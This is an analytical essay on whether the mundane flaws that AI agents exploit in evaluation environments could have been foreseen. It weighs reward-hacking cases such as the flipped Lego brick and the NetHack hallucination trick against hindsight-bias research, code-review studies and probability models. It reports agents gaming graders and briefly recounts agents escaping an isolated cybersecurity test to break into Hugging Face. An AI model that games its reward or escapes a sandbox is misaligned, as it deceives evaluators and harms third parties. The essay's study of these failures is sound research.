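# Why Ordinary Bugs Escape Foresight: The Software Security Analogy and AI Evaluation Environments

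## What is the dispute over exploits that turn out to be simple bugs?

Developers test AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions toward a goal, in evaluation environments. An evaluation environment consists of the task, the machine the agent acts on, its tools and network, and the code that scores it, called the grader. The grader may be a few lines that compare a file with the right answer, a formula over positions in a simulator, or a second AI model that reads the output. Most of this is ordinary software, which contains mistakes. A flaw is a mistake that allows something the designers did not intend, and an exploit is a sequence of actions that uses a flaw.

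Researchers call it specification gaming when an agent scores well by the letter of a task but misses its purpose. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, who compiled the 2018 master list *Specification gaming examples in AI*, used the term only for clear hacks, not for solutions that are merely poor. When the score is a training reward or a benchmark result, the behavior is usually called reward hacking, though *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that people use that term in more than one sense. *MONA* (2025), a paper on training methods, gives a workable definition, which is that the agent gets a high reward in a way its designer would not want if the designer understood it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says such behavior became increasingly evident in the first half of 2025.

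An exploit often has a simple cause, such as a formula that measured the wrong thing. Critics take this as a sign of carelessness. The usual reply is an analogy to software security, where simple mistakes keep turning up in large programs and a mistake can be simple without having been avoidable.

### The flipped block

In a much-cited case, Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind trained a controller for a simulated robot arm (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, 2017). They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn reward. The arm had 7.5 simulated seconds to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Random motion almost never produces a stack, so the program could not learn from a reward for the finished stack alone. So the team added partial rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers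 to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, alongside the reward of 1 for the completed stack.

In the published version, the code counts a brick as grasped once it is 3 cm above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick", according to the paper's list of rewards. That test depends on which point of the brick the code measures, and at some stage of the design the point was wrong. According to *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind post that retells the case, the reward was based on the height of the brick's bottom face. The arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, which put the bottom face on top and earned the reward without a grasp.

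Popov and colleagues mention the flip in half a sentence, alongside two other surprises from the same design work. The arm learned a grip that was useless for stacking, and it learned to hold on to the brick forever, because letting go would have stopped the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. They warn that in a complex task a small mistake in the reward can ruin learning altogether. Their final controllers stacked the bricks from 95.5 percent of 1,000 random starting positions.

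The simulator, the bricks and the reward code are the evaluation environment here, although the team also used it for training. The reward formula is the grader, the badly chosen reference point is the flaw, and the flip is the exploit. The optimizer, which is any process that searches for high scores, is the training algorithm. In more recent cases, it is often a trained agent working on a task. The flaw is mundane, meaning it is of a known kind and easy to understand once someone has pointed it out.

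### Ingenuity, carelessness or expected error

The researchers who first collected such stories were interested in how inventive the solutions were. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) gathered 32 anecdotes from people who breed programs or simulated creatures by mutation and selection. They call a solution creative if it is both original and effective, and the flip might meet that standard. One of their cases closely resembles it. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and at first scored them by the highest point their center of gravity reached, but some grew into tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height of whichever body block had started closest to the ground. Evolution produced a long pole with a heavy head that kicked off, fell head first and swung its foot into the air, which raised the score nearly tenfold without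 a jump.

Krakovna and colleagues accept part of this view. If the aim is to build stronger learning algorithms, they write, specification gaming is a good sign, since the algorithm has found a new way to reach the stated objective. They put the flipped block on a spectrum with Move 37, which startled Go experts in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, and they admit that they have no objective way to tell desirable surprises from undesirable ones. *MONA* suggests that the difference lies in the reward, which is perfectly specified in Go, so a surprising route to a win is still a win. But praising the search doesn't explain why the reward for stacking Lego was flawed. The anecdotes also can't show how common such flaws are, because Lehman and colleagues picked them from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection.

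An exploit that turns out to be a simple bug comes from somebody's mistake, and on a harsher view there is little else to explain. Lehman and colleagues describe an early dispute of this kind. William Punch used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, which a physicists' energy model scored. The best-scoring arrangement had every atom at the same point in space. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's side asked why the physics model had not caught that case. The physicists patched the model, but the next run broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

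Published criticism of designers is mostly mild. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper, treats reward hacking as a reminder to designers to specify how an outcome should come about. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) write that cases that depend on a simulator bug usually become obvious well before anyone deploys the system, and they leave those cases to engineers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) discusses agents that interfere with the code computing their reward, and concedes that whether this becomes a practical problem may depend on how carefully people follow good software design.

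The blunt version gained named defenders in July 2026, after agents running on OpenAI models got out of a supposedly isolated cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian news report that draws on TechCrunch, cites several security specialists. Martin Boone thought the incident looked like human error and should never have happened, Jake Williams spoke of a huge failure of control, and Daniel Card said OpenAI had not put enough effort into the isolation. They were judging one company's network, and in Origo's account none of them applies that judgment to specification gaming in general. Townhall, a conservative outlet, concluded more broadly in *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026) that AI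 remains a tool and that human judgment had failed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) instead calls the incident egregious misalignment.

The closest thing to a general dispute is an objection that Krakovna and colleagues raise against their own argument. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which a bug in the simulator made possible. Readers may find this amusing but irrelevant, since the real world has no simulator bugs. Krakovna and colleagues answer that the bug matters less than the designer's false assumption, probably never put into words, that the simulated physics was sound. Someone who uses an AI system to manage real traffic might similarly assume that the routing software has no vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a person or program can use to break a security rule. In the Lego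 arm example, the designer assumed that a block had been lifted if its bottom face was high. They note that a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other block, and that it is easy to leave out one of these conditions.

This answers the charge of irrelevance, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of carelessness. A critic can reply that finding unstated assumptions is the designer's job, and that security engineers train themselves to do it. The defense then has to claim that the search can never be complete. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) came close to this claim in *Inverse Reward Design*, observing that designers check a reward against the scenarios they think of and that agents inevitably meet others. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) are more direct in *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel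 to the 2018 collection. They acknowledge the temptation to blame the designer, but answer that experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions. On this view, the flip was the designers' error, but care can only reduce such errors, not eliminate them.

### The argument, step by step

Spelled out, the case for expected error runs as follows.

1. Each flaw is mundane.
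2. An evaluation environment has too many places for flaws for anyone to check them all at acceptable cost.
3. The optimizer searches, and it needs only one flaw.
4. So designers should expect some exploit, even when they can foresee no particular one.
5. So the fact that a flaw is obvious in hindsight does not show that preventing it was feasible.
6. Evaluation environments resemble software in these respects.

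Steps 4 and 5 are inferences, and the rest are claims of fact. If the last of those claims holds, decades of experience with software vulnerabilities are also evidence about evaluation environments, which have a much shorter record.

Case histories bear on step 1, as do audits in which reviewers check a benchmark task by task and count its mistakes. One audit, cited in *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, found errors in about a third of the official answers to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that experts had already reviewed. The flipped block and Krcah's creatures fit the description in step 1, but some cases fit it only partly. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which Bird and Layzell evolved a circuit that was supposed to oscillate at 25 kHz. The winning circuit used its own printed tracks as an antenna and amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory.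 Few people would have thought of nearby computers as part of the test, but the scoring flaw was plain, since any output that looked stable over a 2-millisecond sample was rewarded, even noise.

Step 1 also creates a problem for the people who rely on it, because if a flaw is of a known kind, somebody could have known about it. A designer who had heard about the somersaulting pole might well have asked which point of the brick the code was measuring. But Lehman and colleagues report that most such stories had spread only by word of mouth.

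Step 2 needs numbers for how many places could contain a mistake, how often designers make one in each, and how much work it takes to check them. The Lego task is weak evidence here because a patient reviewer could check the three conditions for a proper stack in an afternoon. The evidence would have to come from larger environments, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and environments grew more complex.

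A theorem by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) also bears on this step. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* defines a proxy reward as unhackable if an increase in the expected proxy return can never decrease the expected true return. An agent's expected return is the sum of the rewards for every pair of situation and action, each weighted by how often the pair occurs, so it is linear in those frequencies. If two linear functions rank behaviors differently, some change in behavior will raise one while lowering the other. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which includes every behavior with random choices allowed, the only exception is when one of the two rewards is constant and so gives the agent nothing to pursue. Unless designers write down a reward equivalent to the true one, then, no amount of checking will yield a proxy that is safe against every possible behavior. The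 theorem does not address how likely a given optimizer is to reach the harmful behaviors or how much harm they do.

The useful comparison for step 3 is between weaker and stronger searches in the same environment. Dharna and colleagues describe one from NetHack, a dungeon game in which agents had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. A new training method reached an unprecedented 40 percent success rate. Its agent had stayed on the first level and eaten a yellow mold it had killed, which made it hallucinate. In NetHack, hallucination makes every monster change its appearance at each step. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the grader counted that as success. Earlier algorithms had run in the same environment without finding this trick. The new method's developers speculated that it found the trick because it explored more deeply, which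 is plausible.

Whether step 4 follows depends on how large the many small chances of error are and whether the errors occur together. The chances can add up to near certainty or fall well short of it. Environments that fail again after a repair are at least suggestive evidence for step 4. In a hide-and-seek simulation that Dharna and colleagues recount, the hiders first won by running away across an endless plain. After the researchers added walls, the seekers later learned to surf on boxes, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the walls at just the right angle.

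Psychological research on hindsight bears on step 5, as do records of what designers knew at the time and how much work a fix would have taken. Lehman and colleagues appeal to the hindsight research when they ask readers to grant the original experimenters some leeway. Moving a reference point on a simulated brick takes little work once the flip is on video, but it is much harder to say how much work it would have taken to find the error beforehand. One can also accept step 4 and still resist step 5, because designers who should expect some exploit can perhaps still limit what it reaches. The specialists in Origo's report treat software vulnerabilities as a standing risk, and most of them think the real error was the decision to connect a closed test to third-party package software at all.

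Step 6 needs a comparison between software security and AI evaluation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* made one in 2016, when it described a hypothetical agent that discovers a buffer overflow, a classic memory error in software, in its own reward function. The relevant evidence is the record of software security, considered alongside the ways a test differs from a program under attack, including how much code there is, who or what is probing it, and what happens once a flaw is found. The Lego arm is not an especially close match, because the flip broke no security rule and Popov's team could watch it happen in simulation, change a formula and train again.

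## Does being obvious afterwards mean a flaw could have been prevented?

According to step 5 of the argument, a flaw can be obvious in hindsight even though preventing it was not feasible. One reason to believe this is that people who know how something turned out tend to overrate how predictable it was. The other reason, which would hold even for an unbiased judge, is that checking a spot someone has pointed out takes far less work than searching a whole program for the flaw.

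### Judging with the answer in hand

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating how the event had ended. Each of these four groups was given a different ending, so three of them were given a false one.

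Students who saw no ending rated a British victory 33.8 percent likely on average, compared with 57.2 percent among students who had read that the British won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In all of them, students rated an outcome as more likely if they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. One detail in the passage was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students told that the British won rated the relevance of this detail at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those told that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.11. Similarly, a line of reward code could come to look like a warning sign once the flaw is known.

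Critics who know an outcome may be unable to set it aside, even when they try. In his second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and their estimates for the reported outcome were 9.2 points too high. In the third, he asked 94 students to guess how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points too high. The third task is the closest to judging a designer, because a critic also has to work out what someone else could have foreseen.

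Later research supports the general finding, but the effect is modest and the original experiment has a mixed record. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a small correlation of 0.17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found that knowing the outcome shifted judgments by 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a shift of about 0.35 standard deviations. The effect was larger for trivia questions than for real events and case histories, and an exploit report is more like a case history.

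FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021, finding a shift of 0.60 among 890 participants. Two more recent attempts failed. In one, a preregistered study, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil. It found no significant difference, and an exploratory pooling of all its comparisons gave a shift of only 0.12. A critic's sense that a flaw was foreseeable is therefore probably inflated, but nobody can say by how much in a particular case.

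Mundane flaws may invite more hindsight bias than most events do. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the field, report that the bias grows when an outcome has a straightforward causal explanation. People also mistake the ease of explaining an outcome for certainty that it would happen. "The code measured the wrong face of the brick" is a very easy explanation. The review does not cover reward code, so applying its findings here is an inference.

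The designers' own account also calls for some skepticism, because the reply from software security is one they would like to believe. According to Roese and Vohs, people who were in control of a situation that ended in failure tend to claim that they could never have seen it coming, whereas bystanders tend to claim that they knew it would happen.

Hindsight bias is hard to correct. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people about it has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might do some good. Roese and Vohs recommend asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently. They describe a study of physicians in which giving a reason for each competing diagnosis reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. They advise stopping at two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think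 of more may conclude that the alternatives were implausible. In the data Guilbault and colleagues analyzed, studies that tried to reduce the bias did not find less of it. They also found no relation between expertise and the size of the bias, though the 1991 analysis had found less bias among experts.

Avoiding hindsight bias is probably better than correcting for it. Someone who wants to know whether a flaw was foreseeable can give the same code to people who have not heard about the flaw and count how many find it. Researchers have done this with software vulnerabilities. The count might be low even among careful people.

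### The cost of finding the spot

Fischhoff compares hindsight to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where someone entering from the front could have got lost. The comparison fits the search for a software flaw. Suppose a program has 1,000 places where a certain kind of mistake might sit, and checking each one takes ten minutes. Once somebody names the right place, anyone can confirm the flaw in ten minutes. Checking every place takes about 167 hours, or four working weeks, and covers only one kind of mistake. The reviewer also doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so the search has no natural stopping point.

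A flaw in how Firefox lays out tables shows how wide this gap can become. In HTML, the language of web pages, a table cell can have a rowspan, a number that sets how many rows the cell covers. Firefox stored these row counts in a 16-bit field, which holds values up to 65,535, and it had a cap to stop a page from setting a higher value. But a rowspan of 0 means that the cell extends to the end of its section of the table. A page could set the rowspan to 0, which is under the cap, and then append more than 65,535 rows. The true count no longer fit in the field, and because a 16-bit count returns to 0 after 65,535, the browser continued with a wrong number.

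Mozilla, which develops Firefox, published the flaw in 2026 in a sample of those it had found with the help of AI models. Fuzzers, tools that feed a program large amounts of random input and watch for crashes, had missed it for years, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mozilla does not explain why. A likely reason is that a random page would trigger the flaw only by combining the exact value 0 with tens of thousands of rows in the same table. Confirming the flaw, by contrast, takes what Mozilla calls an "extremely small" test case.

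The cap shows that somebody had already thought about row counts too large for the field. The developers foresaw this kind of flaw in this part of the program and still missed this instance of it. They could have checked the number when the program wrote it into the field, since every route passes through that point. This is sound engineering advice, but following it means finding every field of this kind in a browser with millions of lines of code.

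Mozilla also had to search for its bugs file by file. It ran many jobs in parallel, each restricted to one target file, and essentially told the model that this part of the code contained a bug, which it should find and demonstrate. This search was less laborious than Mozilla's earlier trials with older models, which had produced too many false alarms to be practical at scale because each one takes up a developer's time. Whether a given search was worth making therefore depends on when the designer decided against it.

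### What reviewers find beforehand

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) discusses a 2013 experiment by Edmundson and colleagues that came close to a direct test of foresight. Edmundson's team hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three familiar kinds: SQL injection, in which text typed by a user runs as a database command; cross-site scripting, in which the text runs as code in another visitor's browser; and cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page sends requests in the name of a logged-in user.

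None of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities. More experience did not necessarily make a reviewer more accurate, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that did not exist. The first result would still hold if most of the developers had found six. It therefore shows that a paid reviewer looking for known kinds of flaws in a small program could not be relied on to find every one, but not that any particular flaw was hard to see.

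The 2021 experiment is more useful for that. Braz's team asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program for managing employees' vacations. The researchers did not mention security. One version of the code contained a SQL injection in plain view. The other accepted a negative amount, which gave the user a benefit the program was not meant to allow. Both mistakes come from failing to check input, which the researchers consider easy to detect and fix. Of the 80 people who got the SQL injection, 52 found it, compared with 14 of the 66 who got the negative amount.

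The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind or where, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and 7 more found the negative amount. Even after learning that the 145 lines contained a flaw, 45 of 66 people never found the negative amount. When the researchers showed people what they had missed, they most often explained that they hadn't been paying attention or had focused on other aspects of the code. Fewer said they lacked the knowledge.

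SQL injection is a textbook flaw with a recognizable pattern, and the reason participants gave most often for catching it was that it is common and easy to notice. A negative number doesn't look dangerous until somebody thinks of typing one in. The reference point on the Lego brick and many grading mistakes in evaluation environments seem closer to the negative number, because the code does what it appears to do and the problem comes from an input the designer did not imagine.

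The participants were volunteers working alone online for a five-dollar donation to charity, and only 76 of them found an ordinary bug the researchers had planted in the same code. A team with more at stake would presumably do better. Still, if three people reviewed the code independently and each had the same one-in-five chance of catching the negative amount, all three would miss it about half the time.

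A follow-up experiment gives critics some support. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested 150 participants and found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to the flaws in the code, brought no significant further gain. If the result carries over to AI evaluation environments, a team that never asks anyone to look for ways to cheat its grader has skipped a useful precaution that takes almost no effort.

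### What the charge of carelessness needs

People who call a flaw obvious may be making any of these claims:

- The flaw class was known.
- This instance was easy to see once someone had located it.
- A reviewer would probably have found it beforehand.
- Finding it was worth the cost.

In the cases so far, these claims are not always true together. Numbers too large for their field were a familiar problem long before the Firefox flaw was found, and the flaw is easy to understand once explained, but years of automated testing had not found it. The negative amount was also a known kind of flaw and easy to see once located, but about four in five reviewers missed it on a first reading. A reviewer would probably have found the SQL injection, since about two in three did.

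The charge of carelessness needs the claim about cost. American negligence law has a compact way of putting this, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 in a case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York harbor. A party is negligent if it leaves out a precaution whose burden, *B*, is smaller than the probability of the loss, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

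Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so for a review or a test, *P* should be the amount by which it lowers the probability of the loss. *P* depends partly on the chance that a reviewer would have found the flaw, but whether the review is worthwhile also depends on the size of the loss. A reviewer with a one-in-five chance of finding the flaw may be worth hiring if the possible loss is large, and one who would certainly find it may not be if the loss is trivial.

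Suppose a day of review costs $1,000 and lowers the chance of a bad outcome by two percentage points. The review pays for itself only if the bad outcome would cost more than $50,000. Fixing the flawed reward for Popov's simulated arm meant changing a formula and training again. A flaw in a cybersecurity test could let an agent break into another company's machines. So skipping the day of review could be reasonable for the arm and careless for the cybersecurity test, even if both flaws were equally obvious afterwards.

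Hindsight can distort both sides of the comparison. It makes *P* look too large on the loss side. Fischhoff calculated that telling students about an outcome roughly doubled the odds they gave it, and that the increase tended to be greater for less likely outcomes. Someone who made the same error about a rare exploit would blame a designer for skipping a check that cost one and a half times the loss it could have been expected to prevent. On the burden side, critics see the work of repairing the flaw, which may be a single line, and overlook the work of finding it.

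The law in many countries requires courts to judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known at the time, which is meant to limit hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs cite a series of experiments in which the bias still affected judgments of a defendant's conduct.

Critics have a good answer about the burden of searching, because one search can find many flaws. Four weeks of review would be absurd if it could only catch a mistake in the reference point on a brick, but it might also uncover a dozen other mistakes. A fair comparison weighs the effort of the whole search against all the losses it could prevent. That makes the designer's position harder to defend, particularly now that AI models can do some of the searching.

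It also matters whether the designer had to foresee the specific flaw or only the kind of flaw. Under negligence law, the kind of harm generally has to be foreseeable, but the exact sequence of events does not. Popov's team may have had no way of predicting that the arm would flip the brick. But a designer can expect that a program might find some way to collect the grasping reward without grasping, and that is reason enough to watch a sample of the highest-scoring runs. This precaution works without any theory about where the flaw is, so the effort of searching for the flaw doesn't excuse omitting it.

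The same goes for any quick check that was already standard. If a grader gives full marks to an empty answer, the designer can't use hindsight bias as an excuse, because running the grader on an empty answer takes a minute and doesn't require suspecting any particular line. The physicists whose energy model rewarded a heap of carbon atoms at a single point are in a similar position, since a distance of zero between two atoms is the sort of extreme value that testers routinely try first.

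Hindsight can also bias critics' judgment of which checks were standard, because the check that would have caught a flaw tends to look like one that everybody runs. The best protection is a record from before the failure, such as published guidance, a checklist, or the same team's practice on an earlier project. If such a record includes the check and the team skipped it, the charge of carelessness stands, and hindsight bias does little to weaken it.

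The excuse that a flaw was obvious only afterwards is also weaker when the same kind of flaw happens again. Roese and Vohs point out that people can legitimately use knowledge gained in hindsight for current and future decisions. Once a team has published a description of a flaw, designers of similar environments know what to look for and roughly where, so checking for it takes little more work than confirming it.

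## How do many small chances of error add up to likely failure?

According to step 4 of the argument, designers should expect some exploit even when they cannot say which one. Two formulas show when this claim about probability is right. One gives the chance that an evaluation environment contains a flaw, and the other gives the chance that an agent finds it.

### The chance that a flaw exists

Suppose an environment has *n* places where a mistake could let an agent score without doing the task. A place might be a condition in the reward formula, a file permission or a rule about which network addresses the agent can reach. Suppose also that the designers get each place wrong with probability *p*, and that a mistake in one place makes a mistake elsewhere neither more nor less likely. Each place is then sound with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that all of them are sound is 1 − *p* multiplied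 by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one flaw is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an environment has 200 places where a designer could make an error, and the chance of error in each is 1 percent, the chance that all 200 are sound is about 13 percent, so the chance of at least one flaw is about 87 percent. Designers who get 99 places in 100 right will therefore usually produce a flawed environment. If the chance of error in each place is 0.01 percent, the chance of at least one flaw falls to about 2 percent.

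| Places | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% | 2% |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | 86% | 18% |

The numbers nearly repeat along the diagonals because the chance of at least one flaw depends almost entirely on *n* × *p*, the expected number of flaws. When *n* × *p* is far below 1, the chance is about equal to it. At 1 the chance is about 63 percent, and at 3 it is about 95 percent.

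*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, cites an estimate of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and 10 to 100 times fewer after thorough review. If each line is a separate chance for error, a 200-line grader would have a 45 to 98 percent chance of containing a bug before such a review and roughly a 1 to 33 percent chance afterwards. The chance of an exploitable flaw is lower, because many bugs are of no use to an agent.

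### The chance that a run finds it

A flaw does no harm until an agent uses it. Let *q* be the chance that a single run takes the exploit's route, and let *k* be the number of runs. If the runs are independent, the same reasoning gives the chance that at least one of them takes the route:

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

A route that an agent takes in 0.1 percent of runs has about a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 runs and is almost certain to appear in 10,000.

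This is why a designer's own trials can show no problems. The same route has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in 100 trial runs, and a 95 percent chance of seeing it requires about 3,000. Reinforcement learning increases the risk because *q* does not stay fixed. If a model happens to take a rare route once and is rewarded, training can make it take that route regularly.

More runs raise the chance of an exploit only if the environment contains a flaw. If an environment has a 2 percent chance of containing a flaw, the chance of an exploit stays at or below 2 percent however many times the agent runs. If the chance of a flaw is 87 percent, and the agent exploits a flawed environment in 0.1 percent of runs, the chance of at least one exploit in 1,000 runs is about 55 percent.

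### Why the searcher needs only one flaw

Security engineers often say that a defender has to cover every gap while an attacker needs only one. Suppose an environment has ten flaws. A reviewer with a 90 percent chance of catching each flaw has only a 35 percent chance of catching all ten. An agent with a 10 percent chance of finding each flaw has a 65 percent chance of finding at least one.

But the defender's position is less hopeless than the saying suggests. If the designers fix the flaws the reviewer finds before the agent starts searching, the agent has to find one the reviewer missed. Each of the ten flaws then has a 1 percent chance of being missed by the reviewer and found by the agent, so the agent succeeds about 10 percent of the time. An imperfect review still removes most of the risk, at least if the agent isn't especially good at finding the flaws that reviewers miss.

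The saying also assumes that any one flaw is enough, as it is when a grader gives full marks to an empty answer. An agent that has to get through several barriers in a row needs a flaw in every one, so the designer needs only one to hold. If three independent barriers each fail 10 percent of the time, all three will fail once in 1,000 times.

Designers can't safely dismiss minor flaws, because some exploits combine several vulnerabilities. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) write in *Taking Stock* that an intelligence agency probably has the skill to combine low-value vulnerabilities into a working exploit, while less capable groups may have to wait for one that gives access by itself. Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, used four zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maintainers) in Microsoft products.

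The number of possible combinations also grows faster than the number of flaws. Ten minor flaws make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. If one pair in 100 combined to cause a serious problem, the chance of at least one such pair would be about 36 percent with ten flaws and 85 percent with twenty. A team that ranks its flaws individually and leaves the minor ones unfixed does not check how they combine.

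### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow set out the general theory of how ordinary faults combine. He identified two properties of dangerous systems. Interactive complexity means that the parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned. Tight coupling means that one step follows another too quickly for people to step in. In a system with both, he argued, small failures will sooner or later combine to cause an accident. He called such accidents normal because they come from the way the system is built.

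His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, closed valves blocked the backup supply, a relief valve stuck open, and a light on the control panel suggested that it had shut. Each fault was ordinary. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on technology and safety, quotes Perrow: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

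Perrow was also skeptical of the usual remedy of adding warnings and safeguards. These make the system more complex and can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to produce the meltdown. The same trade-off appears in the formula for flaws. A monitor that watches an agent may catch mistakes elsewhere in the environment, but it is also software, so it adds places where mistakes can occur.

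In *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, Perrow (2011) applies the theory to programs. An integrated design, in which every part can reach every other, is often cheaper and faster to build, but its errors can interact, and engineers can test it only as a whole. A modular design divides the program into parts that meet at narrow interfaces, so engineers can test each part separately and an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. Perrow cites research showing that a major rewrite of Mozilla's software, meant to reduce its complexity, left it more modular than a Linux system. Developers can therefore partly choose how much of this kind of complexity a program has.

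In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Andrew Hopkins objects that Perrow's theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are too poorly defined to show which accidents it covers, and that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects. The first objection matters here because many exploits in evaluation environments fall outside the theory. The flipped Lego brick, for example, required only one badly chosen reference point, with no interaction between faults. The formula for flaws is enough for such cases, and Perrow's theory adds something only when an exploit involves several faults.

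The theory also gives no accident rate. Perrow wrote in 2011 that a software failure that killed 1,000 people or more might be only a matter of time, "five or ten years perhaps". Ten years passed without a clear case. That doesn't refute him, since he hedged the date, but a designer can't use a theory that predicts an accident eventually to judge whether to expect one this year. The systems engineer Nancy Leveson starts from the same features of complex systems and, according to *High reliability organizations*, is more confident that better engineering and organization can help.

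### What an attacker has left

So far the reviewer and the agent have searched the same short list of flaws. In large programs, each side finds only some of the flaws, and the outcome depends on how much their findings overlap. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a blog post on AI and security, models an attacker's arsenal as the vulnerabilities it has found minus those the defender has also found.

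Suppose an attacker finds 20 flaws in a large program. If the defender has a 5 percent chance of catching each one, the attacker can still use 19 on average. If the chance is 95 percent, the attacker can use only one on average. Chauvin calls the first case sparse sampling and the second dense sampling. In sparse sampling, both sides look at small, unrelated portions of the program, so they rarely find the same flaws and the defender removes few of the attacker's. In dense sampling, the defender searches nearly the whole program and leaves the attacker with few or none.

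Missing an average of one flaw is still a problem if an attacker needs only one. A defender with a 95 percent chance of catching each of the 20 flaws has only a 36 percent chance of catching them all. To have a 90 percent chance of catching them all, the defender would need about a 99.5 percent chance of catching each one. Security experts have long treated the sparse case as normal because searching takes so much skilled labor. Chauvin thinks AI models are changing this, and guesses that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, together with earlier tools and models, found 70 to 80 percent of the severe vulnerabilities in the programs it reviewed. At that rate, four to six of the attacker's 20 flaws would remain.

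### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 measured overlap before AI models did much of the searching. Ablon and Bogart studied 207 exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They divided the period into intervals and calculated what share of the group's secret vulnerabilities someone else had made public by the end of each one, removing those from the stock before the next. The median share was 5.76 percent with one-year intervals and 0.87 percent with 90-day intervals. When they treated all 14 years as one interval, the share was 40 percent.

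Herr and colleagues studied 2,679 vulnerability reports, nearly all of high or critical severity, from four software projects. They counted a vulnerability as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. The rediscovery rate was 12.7 percent overall, 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser, 14.0 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for the Android operating system. For OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic, it was 3.5 percent, but that is only 2 cases out of 57.

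The gap is widest over short periods. Three months after the first report, other people had reported 9.5 percent of the Chrome vulnerabilities and 20.2 percent of the Android ones, while the RAND figure for 90 days is below 1 percent. Herr and colleagues attribute most of the difference to what each study sampled and measured. The RAND exploits came from a group that worked much as a government's hackers might, and the study measured how often the public later found the same vulnerabilities as that group, while *Taking Stock* measured how often any two parties reported the same vulnerability to the developers. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups look for different vulnerabilities and use different techniques. Fuzzers often find different flaws from those people find by reading the code.

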